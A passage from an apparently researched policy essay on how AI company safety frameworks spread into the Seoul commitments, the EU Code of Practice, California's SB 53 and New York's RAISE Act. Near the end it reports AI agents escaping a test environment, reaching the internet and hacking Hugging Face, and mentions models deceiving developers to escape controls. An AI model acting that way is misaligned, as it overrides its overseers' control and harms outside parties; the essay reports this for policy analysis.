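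ARC Evals thought such policies could win support both from people who feared an AI catastrophe and from people who thought that fear premature, because development would continue until tests revealed a danger and would then be restricted. It also saw voluntary policies as practice for regulation. Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, and regulators could later borrow what had worked and hire the people who had done the work. A month after publication, ARC Evals revised its text to make clear that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because some readers had worried that the text would suggest otherwise. It also admitted that the science of testing was very new, so tests might miss real dangers or keep raising false alarms.

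Anthropic wanted others to copy its policy, making it what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur. In 2023 it hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies would compete to solve safety problems, and Amodei told the governments at Bletchley that such policies were a prototype for regulation. In the next major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that its approach to risk should be "exportable" and that it aimed to set a new industry standard.

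OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged that other organisations had published Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged more companies to do something similar. The framework covered four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical on each, before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower. A model would rate high for CBRN weapons if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. This threshold is easier to test than Anthropic's "substantially increase the risk", because researchers can recruit biology students and see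 how far they get with the model.

Google DeepMind followed with its own framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies made their commitments in Seoul. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) defined "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model came close to one, the company would apply a plan that took account of the model's benefits and risks. Google DeepMind did not expect any existing model to pose these risks and aimed to fully implement the framework by early 2025.

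Google DeepMind appears to have borrowed some of its testing rules from Anthropic. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the company planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a safety margin of at least sixfold. Anthropic's policy had the same three-month interval and sixfold margin, but it required testing after every fourfold increase in compute, which left some room for error, whereas DeepMind's sixfold interval left almost none. OpenAI's interval was the shortest of the three, at a little over twofold.

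### The British request before Bletchley

In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, Donelan asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The UK government announced on 27 October, in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had published their answers. The government's page of company policies also includes one from Inflection.

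The same day, the UK government released its own list of nine safety processes, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It described six of them as measures that many leading companies had already committed to in July. It added two, on preventing misuse and checking training data. The remaining one, "responsible capability scaling", was essentially the safety framework under a new name.

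British officials divided it into seven practices. A company should assess risks before and after it develops a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and adapt them to each stage of a model's release. It should also prepare to pause, share its assessments with governments and other companies, and make itself accountable through internal rules and outside checks. The government called this list a menu and did not tell companies to adopt any particular combination. Still, the list was more demanding than Anthropic's policy in some ways. For example, the government suggested that companies notify it when a model reached a threshold and again before the model's release.

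Officials asked about scaling policies at almost the same time as the first one appeared, and they drew on academics and research institutes as well as companies, so the government does not seem to have simply copied a company. Their request also put pressure on companies that had no such policy, because the answers would be public. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

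The British government's wording also spread. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that its framework followed the "emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the British term rather than the one ARC Evals and Anthropic used. The company may have learned about the idea from Anthropic and preferred to credit a government over a competitor. Either way, British backing probably made the idea easier for Anthropic's rivals to adopt.

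### The Seoul commitments

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The table compares them with Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| Outcome | What the companies promised in Seoul | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
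|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months |
| | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, with input from trusted actors such as home governments | Thresholds for misuse and self-replication |
| | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | A list of safeguards for ASL-3 models |
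| | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold | A procedure for each possible test result |
| | Keep investing in better assessment and safeguards | A promise to define each new level before reaching it |
| 2. Be accountable | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | A responsible officer who reports to the board every quarter |
| 3. Be transparent | Publish how they carry out the commitments, unless this would add risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit | Publication of test results where possible |
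| | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Red-teaming by outside experts |

Under the Seoul text, each company's framework has the same parts as Anthropic's policy, but the company decides what goes in them. The text does not name biological weapons or any other particular danger, set a test interval, or describe any level of security. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. A company could therefore keep its promise with a framework that Anthropic or ARC Evals would have considered very weak. The strongest commitment is not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

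The Seoul text is closer in wording to the British list than to any company's policy. Anthropic defined thresholds by what a model can do. The British list refers to "risk thresholds", and the Seoul text allows a company to define thresholds by abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the way people use a model. Both government texts refer to the "residual" risk that remains after safeguards, and both ask for thresholds clear enough that someone can tell whether a model has crossed them. The opening of the Seoul text also repeats the eight White House commitments in their original order, from red-teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges, as a list of best practices.

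The idea of company safety frameworks probably passed from ARC Evals to Anthropic, then through the British government to Seoul, where officials combined it with the American commitments of the previous summer. Anthropic was the first to put the idea into practice, but it did not invent it and probably did not write the final wording.

The 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Several saw the commitments as an extension of their own work. In the government announcement, which the education news site FE News published as *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments would promote practices like the company's Preparedness Framework. Amazon's David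 Zapolsky called them in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort "to establish global norms". Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, bringing the number of signatories to 20. They were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) reported that Britain had added them in an update to its online list.

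Of the original 16 signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul text appeared. According to Wildeford, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. Google DeepMind issued a second version of its framework on 4 February. At least half of the signatories therefore had a framework by about the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the months after the summit, also includes frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Magic, which brings the total to eleven. Nvidia later became the twelfth.

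A more recent edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories with no framework: Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

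Nine of the eleven American signatories have published the framework they promised, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 in the United Arab Emirates). The Seoul text named nobody to check whether companies met the deadline and set no penalty for missing it.

The timing suggests that the summit helped bring about the nine later frameworks, since several appeared just before or just after a deadline it had set. Some of these companies might have published frameworks anyway, because customers and governments were beginning to ask about severe risks. But it is hard to see why G42 and Amazon would have acted within weeks of each other without a common deadline.

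### What the frameworks contain

METR has compared the frameworks since August 2024, when there were three. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve published policies on nine elements and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine specify when tests should take place. Only seven include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without such a plan, a company may not test a model hard enough and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

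Counting the elements METR found in each company's framework gives a rough score out of nine, though METR itself does not grade companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. Only Naver, Nvidia and Cohere lack capability thresholds. This does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which also allow thresholds based on estimates of risk.

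These scores measure whether a framework includes an element, not how good it is. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, for example, although xAI describes them as thresholds it "may utilize". G42 has the same score as Google DeepMind but lists only two dangers, biological threats and hacking, whereas Google DeepMind also covers manipulation, AI research and models that work against their developers' intentions. Cohere's framework mostly concerns everyday harms such as malware, discrimination and insecure code. METR also lists an article from the Federation of American Scientists that criticised frameworks for vague thresholds and safeguards that were not cautious enough.

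Biological weapons are among the most common subjects, and the thresholds that METR quotes for them are strikingly similar.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them |
| OpenAI | Anyone with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats |
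| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft | People with medium skills, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Meta | People with low or moderate skills | Acquire known weapons of medium impact |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert | Make a germ that could cause a pandemic |

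Most of these companies describe roughly the same would-be attacker, someone with some education but no expertise. The ASL-3 definition in Anthropic's 2023 policy includes no such person, but OpenAI described a similar one in December 2023, and Anthropic did so in the October 2024 version of its policy. Anthropic may therefore have learned from OpenAI, which had followed Anthropic's example, though both companies also consulted outside experts who could have suggested the idea. The evidence that Microsoft borrowed from OpenAI is stronger, because Microsoft uses the same four levels as OpenAI's 2023 framework, from low to critical, and both companies' critical levels include the phrase "highly dangerous novel threat".

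In other areas the frameworks have diverged. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023, but its second version covers only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its framework by the third version. The companies don't yet agree on much beyond the idea that a leading company should have a framework with thresholds for biological weapons and hacking, so if there is a norm, it is limited to that.

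### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), on how it was meeting its summit promises. The update describes an internal group that reviews risk ratings, a board committee that can delay a release, and tests of OpenAI's models by METR, Apollo Research and the British and American AI safety institutes. It lists activities and mentions no failures, so readers cannot tell whether there were none or OpenAI left them out.

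The results METR collected are more informative. OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models medium for biological risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Its rules allowed the release of models with that rating. It later found that its deep research system, before safeguards were added, was close to giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI was therefore running the tests and publishing some unwelcome results, which is much of a framework's purpose.

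Anthropic has been more open about its mistakes. When it reviewed its first year, Anthropic (2026) reports, it found four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the sample tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
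- In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous, and the three-day delay matters little. The last two lapses are more serious. If testers do not draw out a model's full abilities, a dangerous model can pass, and the margin is meant to catch this kind of error. Anthropic partly improved its practices and partly relaxed its rules. It extended the interval between regular tests from three months to six and acknowledged that it could not yet measure the margin with confidence. The longer interval may have been sensible, since hurried tests are often poor, but it also shows that a company that writes its own rules can remove a breach by changing the rule.

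The policy has changed often since then. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, was the eighth. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and began to publish safety goals and reports on the risks of all its released models. Two months later it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Google DeepMind has also kept revising its framework. In April 2026 it added a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in a note on the blog post that had introduced the framework's third version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

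Safety frameworks based on thresholds depend on someone being able to tell whether a model has crossed one, and this has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

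### China

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to make the commitments in Seoul. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said at the time that developers had a crucial responsibility to ensure safety. MiniMax and 01.AI joined before the Paris summit. None of the three has a published framework on METR's lists, so outsiders can't check what these companies do against stated thresholds or safeguards. Signing may still have benefited them, because it associated them with Google and OpenAI and required little of them.

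In December 2024, Chinese companies made a separate set of domestic AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Chinese and Western developers were now making similar promises and that the Paris summit was a chance for them to agree on safety measures. METR's early list describes the Chinese commitments as mirroring those from Seoul.

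The Chinese commitments came seven months after Seoul, which is consistent with copying, and Zhipu had signed the Seoul text, so at least one Chinese developer knew it well. But similar promises are weak evidence that the Chinese commitments were copied from Seoul, because practices such as red-teaming had by then appeared in the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul text. A Chinese drafter could have taken them from any of the three, or from the same researchers who had influenced Western governments. Chinese companies also had their own reasons to make promises, including the prospect of domestic regulation.

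Chinese laboratories and standards bodies issued risk frameworks in 2025 and 2026. They had even more sources to draw on, including METR's guide, about a dozen company policies and the international safety reports. A common source is therefore at least as plausible as direct copying from an American company. Thresholds that matched one company's unusual wording or numbers would be better evidence of copying, as they are in the case of Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

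A framework from a standards body also differs from the ones that companies promised in Seoul. It can guide a whole industry, including companies that would never have written a policy themselves. However, it does not commit Zhipu or DeepSeek to withhold a model when a particular test goes badly. For that, each company would have to adopt its own thresholds, or the government would have to make the framework compulsory.

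## Safety frameworks in European, Californian and New York law

A company that adopts a safety framework voluntarily can usually break it without a legal penalty. Since 1 January 2026, however, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice agree to do so through a framework.

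In all three places, companies still decide for themselves how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computer operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, cites estimates that about 18 models had passed the threshold by May 2026.

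Developers of these models must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and hacking. The Act does not list writing a safety framework among these duties. EU negotiators settled the Act's main points in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments could not have been their source. Frameworks entered the European system later, through the Code of Practice, which explains how companies can carry out the Act's broadly worded duties.

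The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, but 13 independent experts wrote the text and chaired the four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

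One of the main arguments was over outside evaluation. According to CSIS, industry objected that making it compulsory went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires a company to use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or it cannot find qualified evaluators.

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework, and for each model it identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards. It must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level higher than the model has reached. The signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. After a serious incident, it must make a first report within two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted, and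 within up to 15 days for other harms, depending on the harm.

Every signatory to the chapter must consider four dangers: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework, and the Code brought it back, at least for models offered in Europe.

Otherwise, the Code and the company frameworks agree extensively, according to a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that CSIS cites. Several companies may have written their frameworks with the Code in mind, since they published them around February 2025, when two drafts of the Code were already public. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the drafters copied the companies.

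Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had published a safety framework months earlier, so it presumably objected more to the Code's demands or legal weight than to frameworks themselves. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese company.

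Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

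Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, so the Commission can fine a signatory only by showing that the company breached the Act. When setting the fine, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account. Enforcement can also begin with non-public requests for information, so a lack of announced fines in the first few months would be weak evidence that companies were complying.

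### California's SB 53

California's legislature acknowledged drawing on industry practice more openly than the G7 had. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". They add that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory. This is unusually direct evidence of codification, although the legislators credit the industry as a whole and name no company.

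The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The 10²⁶ figure came from government, in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and state law still uses it even though President Trump rescinded the order. CSIS calls that order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. That may be true of the computing threshold, but Anthropic's policy and the British government's list of safety processes had already described safety frameworks.

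The thresholds in California's SB 53 probably cover more companies in practice than OpenAI and xAI, the only two that CSIS expects. CSIS relies on published estimates that put just three models above 10²⁶ operations, but outsiders often have to guess how much computing power a company used. Anthropic evidently expected the law to apply to it, since it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

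A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company handles ten matters, including:

- how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous abilities
- which safeguards it applies as a result
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- how it manages risks from models that it uses internally.

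The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. These thresholds are far lower than those in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

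One detail of SB 53's definition closely resembles Anthropic's policy. The definition excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but other AI models do not count as sources. Anthropic had left rival models out of its comparison to close the same loophole. Legislators could have thought of this independently, since the loophole is fairly obvious, but this shared detail is better evidence of a link than the shared idea of thresholds.

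Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids companies from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the rules on frameworks and reports, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered by the framework rules.

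### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. According to CSIS, early versions required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed too high a risk. The final law contains none of these provisions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. The original bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶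 operations and cost more than $100 million, but the amendments adopted California's revenue test instead.

The amended law requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. It differs from SB 53 mainly in how officials will supervise companies. Developers must report most safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which could eventually make the state's requirements more detailed than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one.

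The RAISE Act is therefore better evidence that New York copied California than that it copied companies. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving quickly towards California's milder text once it was settled. A company practice can spread this way without further effort from the company that started it.

### Four elements in five texts

The table compares the main parts of a framework in Anthropic's first policy and in the later texts. A plus sign marks something a later text added to Anthropic's policy, and a minus sign marks something it weakened or left out.

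| Text | Thresholds | Safeguards | Publication | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Defined levels for misuse and self-replication | Listed measures for ASL-3 models | Policy, and test results where possible | Attacks on models by outside experts |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | + Input from governments; − no named dangers | − No particular measures | + A promise by many companies; − exceptions for added risk and commercial secrets | − Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
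| EU Code, 2025 | + Four named dangers, including manipulation | + Risks must be acceptable under the company's own criteria before release; − company chooses most measures | + Full framework and model reports for the AI Office; − public summaries only where needed to manage risk | + Required, with two exceptions |
| SB 53, 2025 | + Legal duty to describe them; − company chooses levels | + Legal duty to follow the framework; − no minimum measures | + Legal duty to publish and to explain changes; − redactions allowed | − Companies describe their use of outsiders but need not use any |
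| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | − Disclosure only, after legislators dropped compulsory evaluations |

Over time, the texts became stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Anthropic's policy was the most specific about safeguards. The EU Code has the strongest rule on outside assessment, while the American laws give the public a clearer right to see the framework. CSIS lists publication among the measures common to all the texts it compares, but the texts differ greatly in how much must be made public. A signatory to the EU Code might satisfy the AI Office with a document that outsiders see only in summary, or not at all.

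Some of the similarities probably come from people who worked on more than one text. Bengio supported an earlier Californian bill before working on the Code. CSIS also points to the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that California's governor commissioned before SB 53. Largely the same companies and campaign groups commented in Europe and the United States. CSIS concludes that the texts evolved together and that American states did not import European rules. This conclusion fits the evidence, but such shared development makes it harder to tell how much of any text came from companies.

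### What changes when a framework becomes law

Suppose a company promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, then releases one without the test. Before California's SB 53, critics could complain and customers could leave. Now the state's attorney general can sue if the promise was part of the framework that the law requires. The company can also face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about whether it followed the framework. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework.

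Companies still write the rules that they can be penalised for breaking. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but does not set the level of danger at which they must begin, so a company with lax thresholds can comply by following them. Outsiders already rate many frameworks poorly. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%.

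The penalty may encourage companies to promise less. A commitment to test every three months is easier to enforce than one to test "as appropriate", so a cautious lawyer would prefer the vaguer one. A company can also keep its voluntary commitments separate from its legal duties, as Anthropic did by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document alongside its compliance framework for California. If a court treated only the compliance framework as the one SB 53 requires, Anthropic could break the voluntary policy without a penalty for that breach, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

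Companies can still change an inconvenient rule, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the interval between its tests. SB 53 makes such changes more visible by requiring the company to publish a justification. But the law does not require anyone to approve the change, and it does not forbid a company from weakening its framework.

The law may matter more for companies that had no framework or neglected the one they had. It improves on the Seoul commitments by preventing a large developer from quietly withdrawing its framework when competition intensifies, and by giving employees who discover a violation a protected way to report it.

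### Whether only mild bills pass

CSIS argues that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It compared nine texts: six state bills, the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU Code, and a proposal for legislators that Anthropic published in 2025. The analysis covers developments up to June 2026.

The six bills are a small sample, and only California's SB 1047 had clearly failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that earlier and much stricter bill in 2024. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had passed. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still under discussion, and the Massachusetts bill was one of the mildest.

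The claim is more convincing for individual clauses. New York removed compulsory outside evaluations and the ban on releasing high-risk models. California added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then deleted it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. None of the later bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

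Illinois is a serious exception, as CSIS acknowledges. It approved SB 315, which requires third-party evaluation, although neither SB 53 nor most company frameworks require it. A stricter rule can therefore pass even if companies have not already adopted it.

Utah provides the opposite exception, a bill that met federal opposition and failed despite its similarity to existing law and industry practice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), HB 286 used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and would have given developers the same 15 days to report incidents. It would also have required some chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to it.

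Even the laws that passed go beyond what companies were already doing. SB 53 has penalties, and it also has whistleblower protection and a deadline for reporting incidents to a government, neither of which is in the Seoul commitments. The evidence supports a narrower claim than CSIS makes: up to mid-2026, legislators found it easiest to require what leading companies already did, and some managed to add other duties.

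In September 2026, after the analysis ended, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these laws do not require developers to have an audit, so they fit the earlier pattern. But nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. CSIS had described the kill switch as an idea that had lost support.

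### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law could still preempt, or override, state laws on frontier AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump then told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

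An executive order can direct federal officials but cannot by itself repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that opposes preemption by the executive, has made this argument throughout the dispute. OpenAI took a similar view before the order, telling the White House in a submission that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress" (quoted in Mondaq, 2025).

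The administration has nevertheless kept up the pressure. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado had by then replaced its original law with a milder one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's law was not about frontier safety frameworks, but the episode suggests that a lawsuit can pressure a state even without a judgment.

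The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 53. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

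The bill's direction changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Technology companies want a single national standard, which a federal minimum would give them only if no state went further.

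SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under an equally strict federal system instead of the state's. Neither the executive order nor the proposals in Congress had displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. New York's law was due to take effect within weeks, just before the new Congress met.

### Enforcement so far

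A serious accident in July 2026 revealed a gap in SB 53. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger the law's disclosure or enforcement rules.

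The reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company can therefore lose control of its agents for days, during which they attack another business, without having to file a report.

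OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger protections against models that evade internal security. SB 53 already requires frameworks to address internal use, so the proposal would mainly require companies to take specific measures on a subject they already have to describe. OpenAI suggested defining serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

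California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

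These claims resemble the central idea of SB 53, that a company should have to do what it said it would do. The only penalty for breaking a framework under SB 53 is a fine, but the older laws offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

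Private groups are also using the unfair competition law. On 12 November four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They could not have sued directly under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce its framework duty.

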